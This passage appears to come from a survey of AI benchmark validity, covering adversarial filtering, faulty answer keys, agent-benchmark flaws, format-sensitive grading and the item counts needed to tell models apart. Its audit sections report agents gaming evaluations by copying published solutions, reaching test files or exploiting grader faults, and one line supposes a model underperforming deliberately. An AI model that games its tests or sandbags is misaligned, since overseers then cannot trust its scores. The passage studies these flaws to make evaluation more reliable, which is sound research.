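2. Use RoBERTa to turn each of the other 47,000 questions into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
3. Train 64 simple linear classifiers to predict the right option from the embedding, each on a different random set of 10,000 questions.
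4. Give each question a score, which is the share of correct predictions by classifiers that did not train on it.
5. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer than 500 score at least 0.75.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until fewer than 500 questions reach that threshold.

AFLite removed a pair of questions about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored some blocks because he found "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. A model can solve both by matching the positive word to the thing the monkey loved. AFLite kept a question in which Robert wakes up at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" has less time to get ready for school, because neither name has a positive or negative association to match. The final set had 12,282 questions, on which people scored 94% and the best model 79.1%.

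Nobody knows which real questions contain shortcuts, so Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, 2020) also tested AFLite on artificial data with a planted shortcut. They arranged points from two classes in rings, which a linear classifier can't separate, then gave 75% of the points an extra feature that revealed their class, which let the linear classifier do the task. After AFLite removed most of the points with the planted feature, the linear classifier struggled again, while a more flexible one still succeeded.

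They then applied AFLite to SNLI, a benchmark in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows accuracy before and after filtering with two models.

| | Original | Filtered with a weak model | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, shown only the second sentence | 72.0% | 53.6% | 48.5% |
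| People | 88.1% | 82.3% | 77.8% |

The models in the filtered columns also trained on less data, but this explains little of the drop. RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on a random sample as small as the most heavily filtered set. The partial-input baseline in the second row fell by over 23 points, so many of the removed items contained cues. But people's scores also fell by about 10 points. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove genuinely easy items, since a classifier can predict their answers too. The 30-point drop therefore doesn't measure how much of the original score came from shortcuts.

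### Writing items that fool a model

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a web platform where people write new items to fool a current model. *DynaSent* (2020) used it for sentiment analysis, which classifies a text as positive, negative or neutral. A worker picks a label and edits a sentence from a review until the model gets it wrong but other people would still agree with the label. The worker sees the model's prediction after each attempt. For the negative label, a worker might write, "I would happily drive an hour to avoid eating here again." Other people then check the successful examples, which the researchers can use to train a stronger model for the next round.

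The validated error rate is the number of model errors that other people confirm, divided by the number of examples written. It ranged from 33% to 44% on the platform's first four tasks. One of these tasks had the same format as SNLI, but models that scored above 90% on SNLI scored no higher than 50% on the second and third rounds of adversarial items.

Adversarial items cost about $1.00 each to write and check, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for ordinary ones, and the cost rises as models improve because more attempts fail. In the later rounds of the SNLI-style task, crowd workers fooled the model in fewer than one in ten attempts. Kiela and colleagues argue that the items may still be worth the extra cost if they remain useful for longer.

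### Hard for one model or hard for all?

Items that people write to fool a model may reflect that model's weaknesses more than the difficulty of the task, the same objection that Bowman and Dahl raise to adversarial filtering. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) adds that sets of such items may overemphasise rare events. Kiela and colleagues concede that they cannot account for future models, but suggest collecting items with several different models and testing on every round as well as on ordinary data.

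Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how much the choice of filtering model affects scores. They used each of 18 models in turn to filter the test items of four datasets with AFLite, then ran all 18 on every filtered set. Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, a benchmark like SNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45% (guessing would give about 33%).

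The ranking of the 18 models depended on which model did the filtering. Some of this is probably noise, because a few items can change the order when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%. But noise would not explain why a model tended to fall several places, and never rose, on sets filtered with the same underlying model. Items that people wrote to fool a model seemed to have a similar effect. RoBERTa scored well below chance on the rounds written to fool it, although Phang and colleagues had too few such datasets to draw a firm conclusion.

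Filtering also favoured items on which human annotators had disagreed. Simple arithmetic shows why filtering can concentrate faulty items. Suppose that a share q of the candidate items have a wrong answer in the key. The filtering model gives the listed answer on a share a of the sound items and a share b of the faulty ones, and the designer keeps only the items on which it does not. The faulty share of the final set is then

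q(1 − b) / [q(1 − b) + (1 − q)(1 − a)]

Adversarial filtering keeps the items a model appears to get wrong, including some where the answer key is wrong. If 5% of candidate items are faulty and the model gives the listed answer on 80% of sound items and 5% of faulty ones, 20% of the final set is faulty. If a stronger model gets 95% of the sound items right, that share rises to 50%. Better models make fewer real mistakes, so errors in the answer key account for more of their apparent ones.

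Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions filtered to exclude those that leading models could answer, contains many errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of its physics questions and found 16 with reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. *HLE-Verified* (2026) confirmed 668 of the exam's items as correct and had experts revise another 1,143. It isn't clear how many of these errors are due to the filtering, since expert-level questions are hard to write correctly anyway.

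Benchmark designers can remove some faulty items by testing them on people. For Humanity's First Exam, the set of easy questions described earlier, Kelly and colleagues dropped every original question that fewer than three of four people had solved. If ambiguity had been the main reason models failed on the rest, models should have done better on the questions that all four people solved than on those that only three solved. Instead, 13 of the 18 models did worse on question families whose original question all four people had solved. Testing items on people is impractical when only a few specialists can answer them.

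Many recent benchmarks use a panel of models to filter items. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) accepted mathematics questions only if at most three of five models answered them correctly. Its guidelines also told contributors that models should not fail merely because they misread a symbol or had not yet learned the source material. A panel spreads the disadvantage over several models, but those models are still tested on items chosen partly because they failed them. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) calls this circular analysis.

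The choice of items can also favour a whole family of models. The same paper describes a near-tie between models descended from Llama and Qwen, two families of open models. On two benchmarks, sorting the questions by two features that predicted which family would do better produced gaps of six to eleven points in either direction. Designers can avoid the circularity by leaving the filtering models out of the ranking or reporting their scores separately.

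### When is a difficult item informative?

Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *BenchBench* that a difficult item is useful only if it is well posed and still distinguishes between models. They asked language models to write questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe or intend). Some of the questions were meant to exploit typical weaknesses of models. Automatic checks and model judges then removed questions that were ambiguous, had wrong answers or broke the rules, leaving 14,893 of 16,669. At least ten models answered each remaining question.

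For questions with an objectively checkable answer, Zheng and colleagues calculated discrimination, the correlation across models between success on the question and success on the others:

discrimination of item i = corr(cᵢ, T₋ᵢ)

Here cᵢ is 1 if a model answers item i correctly and 0 otherwise, and T₋ᵢ is the model's score on the other items. If the answer key is wrong for a question, strong models may lose the point more often than weak ones, which makes the correlation negative. The table shows the results for the six models that wrote questions in every subject.

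| Question writer | Questions removed | Mean discrimination of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 |

The two columns have a correlation of about −0.62, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as a sign that many sets look hard only because their questions are faulty or ambiguous. The evidence is weak because there are only six writers, so the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.95 to 0.38. Without GPT-5 mini, the correlation is only about −0.15.

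Their rule for judging adversarial questions doesn't depend on that correlation. The adversarial questions that Qwen3-Next wrote for the Chinese theory-of-mind set lowered strong models' accuracy by 62.1 points compared with its standard questions. This drop needs a closer look before it is credited to excellent adversarial design, because across all subjects, Qwen3-Next also had the most questions removed and the lowest discrimination. Zheng and colleagues want designers to report the accuracy drop, the number of questions removed and the discrimination together.

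A well-posed item that separates models can still reward a shortcut, as in the earlier example of word problems copied from a homework website. The BenchBench rule guards against noise, but designers need other controls to find out why the leading models succeed.

### What does a system that does nothing score?

Agent benchmarks usually test whether an agent has reached a goal, such as a changed booking or a repaired program. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) observe in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* that many of these benchmarks record everything the agent does but score only the final outcome. An agent that finds and repairs a fault can therefore get the same score as one that writes a fragile patch that happens to pass the tests.

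*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for trusting an agentic benchmark's score. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the capability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task.

The airline part of τ-bench, a customer service simulation, fails the first condition. In 38% of its tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the grader passes any agent that leaves the booking records unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

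A do-nothing agent is a negative control, a system known to lack the capability that should therefore score near zero (or near chance on a multiple-choice test). Other negative controls include agents that act at random and the partial-input baselines described earlier. A do-nothing agent takes very little compute to run, and designers don't have to guess in advance what is wrong with the benchmark. However, it only detects flaws that reward inaction.

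Subtracting the do-nothing score doesn't repair the benchmark. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 airline tasks, 38 of which are impossible. If it passed all the impossible tasks, it completed only 22 of the 62 possible ones, or 35%. If it failed all the impossible tasks by changing bookings it should have left alone, it completed 60 of the 62, or 97%. Reporting scores for possible and impossible tasks separately would distinguish these two cases. The grader could also require the agent to tell the customer why the request is impossible, which a do-nothing agent wouldn't do.

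Zhu and colleagues combined their two conditions with rules for reporting results to make the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It covers, for instance, whether the designers have isolated the agent from the answers, whether the grader can handle correct answers in an unexpected form, and whether the report compares agents with trivial baselines. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. They also measured the effect of several flaws.

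| Benchmark | What agents do | Flaw | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline part | Help customers | Inaction passes impossible tasks | 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Write software | Agents can reach the test files | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Write code for graphics processors | Tests cover too few conditions | 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Use websites | Grader accepts some wrong or empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
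| OSWorld, browser part | Operate a computer | Websites changed after release | 28 points too low |

The SWE-Lancer figure is the score an agent could get by exploiting the flaw, and does not imply that any published result did so. The KernelBench figure, by contrast, comes from re-examining programs that an AI system had produced.

Odd patterns in trial runs can also expose flaws. In CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on vulnerable websites, agents succeeded at one type of attack suspiciously often. Zhu and colleagues traced this to a fault in the setup, and success rates fell by 10% after they fixed it. They also found that the grader gave credit for another type of attack without checking that it had worked. Overall, applying the checklist reduced overestimation of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

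Newer benchmarks are starting to include these checks. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) presents a benchmark in which agents try to improve published machine-learning methods. The benchmark withholds the test data from the agent being assessed, has a second agent calculate the score, and uses a third to inspect each run for attempts to game the evaluation. The designers checked the third agent's judgements against human ones.

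### Was the capability necessary?

A checklist can show that a benchmark has a weakness, but not whether a particular agent benefited from it. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed HackDetect, an audit that checks for this in the records of completed runs. The audit is based on what they call protocol validity. The protocol is everything that leads from the task to the score, including what the agent can see and change, the feedback it gets and how the grader assigns points. A protocol is valid if agents still need the capability the benchmark claims to measure in order to succeed. Protocol validity is weaker than task validity, which also requires the capability to be sufficient for success, so it covers agents that get credit without the capability but not agents that have it and fail.

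The audit has three parts:

1. Exposed: did the protocol make available some information or control that the agent was not supposed to need?
2. Used: did the agent use it?
3. Credited: did the affected work earn points?

Suppose an agent repairing a program opens a file containing the official solution. Its score is misleading only if the agent copies the solution and earns points for the copied work. The one exception to this rule of access, use and credit is a grader that gives full marks to an empty submission, which produces a misleading score even though the agent exploited nothing.

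Searching the web is normal behaviour for an agent and may not break any rule, but it undermines a test of independent reasoning if the answer is online. Shao and colleagues therefore sort the problems by the part of the protocol that needs repair.

| What is exposed | Repair |
|---|---|
| A public answer | Remove clues to where the task came from, and use answers that agents can't look up |
| Hidden files or settings | Keep evaluation material physically separate from the agent |
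| A predictable pattern in generated tasks | Vary or hide the way tasks are generated |
| Feedback that reveals the answer | Limit what the feedback discloses |
| A fault in the grader | Check submissions for validity, reset the system between stages and try to break the grader before release |

HackDetect first selects suspicious events from the record of a run. A language model, GPT-5.5, then judges each event against the task's rules and must cite specific evidence. A final check confirms that the cited evidence exists and matches what the agent did, what it submitted and what the grader credited.

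### What did the audit find?

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks and found misleading scores in 431 of them, or 18%. For five of the benchmarks they audited only runs that already looked suspicious, so the 18% is not an estimate of how common misleading scores are. Most of the cases, 331 of the 431, came from Frontier Science, a set of scientific research tasks from OpenAI. The rate was 67.0% there and 66.7% on AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks, but at most 21.7% on any other benchmark and zero on several.

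The 67.0% figure describes the 494 successful runs covered by the Frontier Science audit, not all 960 attempts. In most of the misleading runs, the agent had found the paper on which the task was based and copied its solution. The rates for the two models tested were similar, at 65.0% for GPT-5.5 and 69.7% for Kimi K2.6.

Finding the right paper is a useful research skill, and the scores might be good evidence of it. But Shao and colleagues take the intended capability to be independent derivation, and most of these successes don't show that an agent can solve a problem whose answer nobody has published.

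Because the judge is a language model, its verdicts need checking too. On 21 hand-labelled runs from MLS-Bench, a machine-learning benchmark, the judge's verdicts matched the human labels every time, including on runs in which an agent had read a hidden file but not used it. On 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science runs, the judge found 29 of the 38 cases of copying (76%) and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine solutions, so 94% of its reports of copying were correct.

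That 94% depends on copying being common. If 5% of runs involved copying and the judge had the same error rates, only about one in five of its reports of copying would be correct. Its false-alarm rate must be lower on some other benchmarks, since it flagged none of the 820 runs from the sets where the audit found no misleading scores. But 12 genuine solutions are too few to estimate the rate well, and designers would need to recheck the judge on each new benchmark. On Frontier Science, GPT-5.5 was also judging its own runs.

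### How much does a shortcut add?

To measure the effect of a shortcut on a score, Shao and colleagues define the gap

G = S_exploit − S_intended

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent that scores 0.9 with access to a leaked answer and 0.3 without it has a gap of 0.6. The judge does not estimate G. Someone has to provide the second score, for example by closing the loophole and running the task again. Only five cases had a suitable comparison.

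| Case | What was exposed | G | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | Fault in the grader | 1.00 | Rescoring after a check for invalid submissions |
| EdgeBench, first case | Fault in the grader | 0.859 | Scores reported by the benchmark's makers |
| EdgeBench, second case | Revealing feedback | 0.835 | Scores reported by the benchmark's makers |
| Specially built test of causal reasoning | Predictable pattern | 0.621 | Versions of the task without the pattern |
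| Frontier Science | Public answers | 0.447 | Runs that did not rely on the source paper |

The range of 0.45 to 1.00 shows that a shortcut can account for most or all of a score, but five cases can't show how much shortcuts add on average. Shao and colleagues built one of the tasks to demonstrate a flaw, and two other cases come from problems found while EdgeBench was being built.

The Frontier Science gap may also be harder to interpret than the others. Runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, while the rest averaged 0.403. If papers were easier to find for easier tasks, or if more capable runs were better at finding them, some of the gap would have existed anyway. Running every task both with and without web access would settle this, at roughly twice the cost.

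An audit can also miss shortcuts that leave few traces. Shao and colleagues built three test cases in which the submitted code looked competent and broke no obvious rule. They could see the shortcut only by comparing the code with how the benchmark generated or timed its tasks. Because a stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier agents never used, Shao and colleagues recommend repeating the audit whenever the tasks, the agents or the grader change.

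## When does a low score hide a capability?

Stricter tests reduce false credit, but they give capable systems more ways to fail. A model that can solve a problem may still lose the point because it wrote the answer in an unexpected form, reached its compute limit or was marked wrong by a faulty grader. These failures are misses, the second of the two detection errors.

### Competence and performance

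Cognitive scientists distinguish what a system knows (competence) from what it does on a particular occasion (performance). Firestone (2020) applied this distinction to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, drawing on examples from psychology.

Babies' poor motor control hides what they know about gravity. They drop their toys as if they knew nothing about it, but when psychologists showed them puppets and other objects, some of which floated without support, they stared longer at the floating ones, as if they had expected them to fall.

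Chimpanzees raised around English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. To find out, researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim with a human family and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since signing doesn't require speech, his failure made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for language itself.

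Voudouris and colleagues describe a similar obstacle in AI. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and a common number such as 100 may be a single token. This makes it hard for models to add 100100100 and 999999, and they do much better at arithmetic when researchers reduce this obstacle. A tester who ignored tokens would under-attribute, meaning they would deny a capability the model has.

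The opposite risk is crediting a model with a capability it lacks, since anyone who believes the model has it can blame each failure on some obstacle. The study of Nim suggests a fair rule: a failure counts as evidence of incapacity if it persists after the suspected obstacle is removed.

### Auxiliary task demands

An auxiliary task demand is a difficult part of a task that is unrelated to the capability being tested. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) took this idea from developmental psychology and tested it on 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. To test grammar, they asked each model which of two sentences was more correct. They also compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences, which doesn't require the model to understand a question about grammar.

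They called the difference between two such methods the demand gap. Where the results were accuracies, they measured it in log odds:

demand gap = ln[p_low / (1 − p_low)] − ln[p_high / (1 − p_high)]

Here p_low is accuracy on the low-demand version and p_high is accuracy on the high-demand version. A model that scores 80% on the low-demand version and 60% on the high-demand version has a gap of about 0.98. Smaller models tended to have larger gaps, and the pattern was statistically significant in three of the four areas tested. A demanding test can therefore exaggerate the difference between a weak model and a strong one.

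Designers can lower a test's auxiliary demands without making the tested skill easier. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, while putting the same sum into a story changes the auxiliary demands, such as reading.

Hu and Frank also counted choosing from a list as less demanding than producing an answer, but Chandak and colleagues treated multiple choice as a source of false credit because the options contain cues. The right view depends on the claimed capability. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) count a demand as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the capability. If the claim is that a model can solve equations, producing the solution is part of the capability, so it is not an auxiliary demand.

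### The missing answer line

Strozzi (2026), in *Procedural-Skill SFT Across Capacity Tiers*, shows how much a strict format can lower a score. The benchmark had 200 short reasoning tasks. For 167 of them, a program looked for a line beginning with "ANSWER:" and failed any response it could not parse. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 78.5%. When a stronger model graded the same responses by their content, the score rose to 95.5%.

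The responses had not changed, so the 17 extra points came from the grading. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also gave Haiku 95.5%, so the increase probably wasn't due to the new grader, Claude Opus 4.7, favouring a model from the same company.

A small Qwen model's score rose from 0% to 85%. This change is more dramatic but harder to interpret, because Strozzi generated new responses for the second score. A language model had also graded the other 33 tasks the first time, so the missing answer line cannot fully explain the 0%.

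Strict formats can also change rankings. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared a pattern-matching grader with a language model whose verdicts agreed with human ones 97.5% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen-3 32B scored 23.8 points lower with the pattern matcher and fell about 18 places among 36 models. The much smaller Qwen-3 4B lost only 3.2 points, so larger models are not always less affected.

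### What does a matched control look like?

A matched control tests the auxiliary skill without testing the capability. To check whether the answer line is a problem, a designer could give the model the correct answers and ask it only to write them in the required form. If the model often fails, the format is probably lowering its score on the real test.

The designer can then adjust the score. Suppose that a model earns 60% and that the grader cannot read 25% of its answers. If the unreadable answers are right as often as the readable ones, the model's accuracy is

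0.60 / (1 − 0.25) = 0.80

Without that assumption, the accuracy could be anywhere from 60%, if every unreadable answer is wrong, to 85%, if every one is right. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026) used several such assumptions to compare models across Indian languages. For one model, about two-thirds of a 13.2-point gap between two language families depended on how the researchers scored unreadable answers.

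An output format can also disrupt a model's reasoning, which better grading alone won't fix. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that asking for a format such as JSON or LaTeX lowered the average accuracy of all six open models they tested, even with tolerant grading. Three of the four closed models lost little or nothing when the researchers only requested the format. Letting a model answer freely and then reformat its answer recovered most of the loss. For Qwen3-32B, writing directly in LaTeX lowered writing quality by 6.8 points, while reformatting afterwards lowered it by 0.5.

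A retry of this kind should only let the model fix the format of its answer. If the grader also reveals that the answer was wrong, the model gets a second guess.

Matched controls could also help settle disputes about structural variation. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over puzzles in which a model must continue a pattern of letters. Models did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Critics replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which language models do badly without tools. A designer could test this by asking the models only to find the letter two places after M in the shuffled alphabet. If they can do this but still fail the puzzles, trouble with counting is unlikely to explain the failures.

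Comparisons with people can also hide a model's capability if only the people get to prepare for the task. In one study that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, people outperformed language models on deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When another researcher gave the models a few examples, the models did as well as the people or better.

### Tests that reject correct answers

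SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads the problem description and changes the code, and it succeeds only if the changed code passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove unfair ones.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) examines whether this slow progress was due to the models or the problems. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

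| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that the description never mentions |
| Tests check for something the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The tests cover three bugs, but the description covers one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | — |

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If no fair solution could pass those, the highest possible score would be about 84%, not far above the best result at the time.

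Some models passed faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning mentioned release notes that named a parameter the tests required but the problem description omitted. OpenAI also probed one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three reproduced details of some original problems or fixes. A faulty test can fail a capable model that wasn't trained on the fix but pass one that memorized it.

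OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which had 731 public tasks. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 of those tasks. In one, the tests required an "is not one of" check to return "false" for a number that was not in the list. OpenAI later published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. It estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

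In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). This is more than double OpenAI's estimate, partly because it includes 223 tasks in which they changed only the grading files. In 141 tasks, the main fault was that the tests required something the instructions did not state.

When engineers repaired instructions after a confirmed complaint, a second engineer had to solve the task using only the new text. The second engineer served as a positive control, a test-taker known to have the capability and who should therefore pass. This complements the do-nothing agent, which should fail. The original solution is a weaker positive control because the tests were written to fit it.

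Label errors are especially common among tasks that look hard. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a training collection built much like SWE-bench. They had AI agents write alternative fixes that followed the instructions, then ran the hidden tests on them. Of the tasks that a small model never solved in eight attempts, 74% had tests that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved.

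These rates depend partly on AI judgements about which fixes were reasonable. Two human annotators both agreed with 33 of 45 such judgements. Repairing the tasks gives more direct evidence. When Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to the instructions, the model's successes rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight, while unchanged tasks showed no average gain. On one task, adding a single sentence raised the number of successes from zero to seven.

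### Tools, budget and attempts

Even with sound tests, a score depends on how far the testers' instructions, tools and limits let the model show the capability. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* project upgraded the software around the models, the test environments and the token limits. Scores rose significantly, but because the changes were made together, the increase doesn't show which one mattered most.

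*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with larger token budgets and repeated submissions. The institute concluded that a fixed budget can systematically understate what agents can do. More computing helped most when agents could check their own work, for example by running code, but did little on a medical benchmark, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Agents use thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute, millions on hour-long tasks and billions on week-long tasks. A budget that is more than enough for short tasks can therefore be too small to complete long ones.

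Better elicitation doesn't always change the result much. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a large study of safety benchmarks in which the software around six leading models had only small effects once the answer format was held constant.

Repeated trials help to distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that rarely does it. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

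1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Readers can conclude little from a report that a model never solved a task unless they know the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, and a 96% chance in 64. Eight failures in a row are consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a success rate as high as 31%. After 64 straight failures, that upper limit falls to about 5%.

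One success is not always evidence of capability. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question has a 94% chance of at least one right answer in ten attempts, so designers should compare the success rate with the rate expected from guessing. The required rate also depends on the use. An agent that can test its own code may need only one good attempt, but one that does bookkeeping has to be right nearly every time.

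A model might also underperform deliberately, in which case giving it more attempts may not help. Similarly, an animal that recognises itself can fail a mirror test because it has no interest in removing the mark on its body.

### Each control has a price

Loose tests are also a problem. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for about half of SWE-bench Verified and rejected 19.78% of the solutions that had previously passed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. But before reporting these results, they found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, some added tests were tied to details of the original solution (*Patch correctness in automated program repair*, 2026). They revised or removed those tests, which might have rejected valid alternatives.

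Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and stricter tests reduce these rates to 85% and 10%. A pass becomes much stronger evidence that a solution is correct, because the likelihood ratio rises from about 3.2 to 8.5. But the grader now rejects 15% of correct solutions instead of 5%.

Other changes to a test involve similar trade-offs.

| Change | Error it can reduce | Error it can increase |
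|---|---|---|
| Require written answers instead of choices | Credit for using cues in the options | Misses caused by format or matching errors |
| Change the structure of a problem | Credit for practised procedures | Misses caused by an extra skill, such as counting |
| Allow more attempts, with feedback | Misses caused by bad luck | Credit for guessing |
| State every requirement in the instructions | Misses caused by hidden requirements | Credit for following hints about the solution |

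Removing a faulty item can reduce both missed capabilities and false passes, but finding the faults takes work. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing flagged tasks. Where a trade-off remains, the right balance depends on which error does more harm. A company that wants an agent to change its software unsupervised may prefer strict tests and accept more misses, while a regulator looking for a dangerous capability has more reason to worry about a miss.

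## How many items does it take to tell models apart, and what does scale cost?

Even a fair test gives a noisy score, because a different set of items from the same source would give a slightly different result. The fewer items a benchmark has, the larger the difference between two models must be for the benchmark to detect it. Designers can often add items with little effort, but this only reduces noise, and the items that take the least effort to add are often the least informative.

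### The noise in a score difference

Suppose that a model has a probability p of answering an item correctly. Each item adds 1 or 0 to its total, and the variance of that result is p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n, so the standard error of the score, its typical distance from p, is

SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]

If two models answer separate sets of n items, their errors are unrelated and the variances add. The standard error of the difference, as given by Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, is then

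SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

By the usual 95% standard, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error. Solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

For scores of 80% and 82%, the term in square brackets is 0.16 + 0.1476 = 0.3076 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so each model has to answer about 3,000 items. For scores of 80% and 70%, about 140 items are enough.

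These numbers are still too low for planning a benchmark. If the true gap is two points, the observed gap will fall below two points about half the time, and a test with 3,000 items will then miss the difference. To detect the difference 80% of the time, a designer has to replace 1.96 in the formula with 1.96 + 0.84. This raises the requirement to about 6,000 items for the two-point gap and 290 for the ten-point gap.

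### Giving both models the same items

Most benchmarks give every model the same items. This reduces noise because models tend to find the same items hard, so an unlucky choice of items lowers both scores together. Let d be the share of items that exactly one of the two models gets right. On each item the difference between the models is 1, −1 or 0, and its variance is d − (p_A − p_B)². The number of items needed to reach the 95% threshold becomes

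n = 1.96² × [d − (p_A − p_B)²] / (p_A − p_B)²

If two models scored 80% and 82% and their successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 31% of items, and the formula would again give 3,000 items. If they disagree on only 10%, the formula gives about 960. Detecting the difference 80% of the time then takes about 1,950 items instead of 6,000.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared the two methods on 40 pairs of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The paired method needed fewer items, by a median factor of 2.15. Even so, 11 of the 40 gaps were so small that the benchmark would detect them less than 80% of the time. The same was true of four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions.

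A gap can fall short of this standard and still be real. On HellaSwag, two models were 0.46 points apart after 10,042 items. One version of the significance test gave a p-value of 0.049 and another gave 0.054, on either side of the usual 0.05 cut-off. Kotawala calculated that the benchmark had about half the items needed to detect a gap of that size.

It is also easy to miscalculate how many items a paired test needs. For models scoring 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.30 between their results, the correct number is 1,028. Kotawala showed that a designer who multiplies the output of a common sample-size calculator by one minus the correlation can get 515 instead. Three of the five tools and formulas Kotawala tried led to this error because they account for only one model's share of the variance.

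Small benchmarks can still give useful results if their makers report the smallest gap they can detect. *PolyRoute* (2026) presents a multilingual benchmark with 322 test items. The five best specially trained systems disagreed with one another on an average of 3.6% of the items. At a stricter 99% standard, the benchmark could reliably detect gaps of at least 3.6 points among them, but the largest actual gap was 2.8. Each language has only about 26 items. At that size, two systems that disagree on a quarter of the items would need to be 34 points apart for the benchmark to distinguish them, so *PolyRoute* does not rank systems by language.

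### Related items and multiple comparisons

The formulas above assume independent items. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and misreading one passage may cause several wrong answers. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error was 3.05 times as large, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. In Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro, grouping questions by subject similarly raised the number of unresolved gaps in the top ten from four to six.

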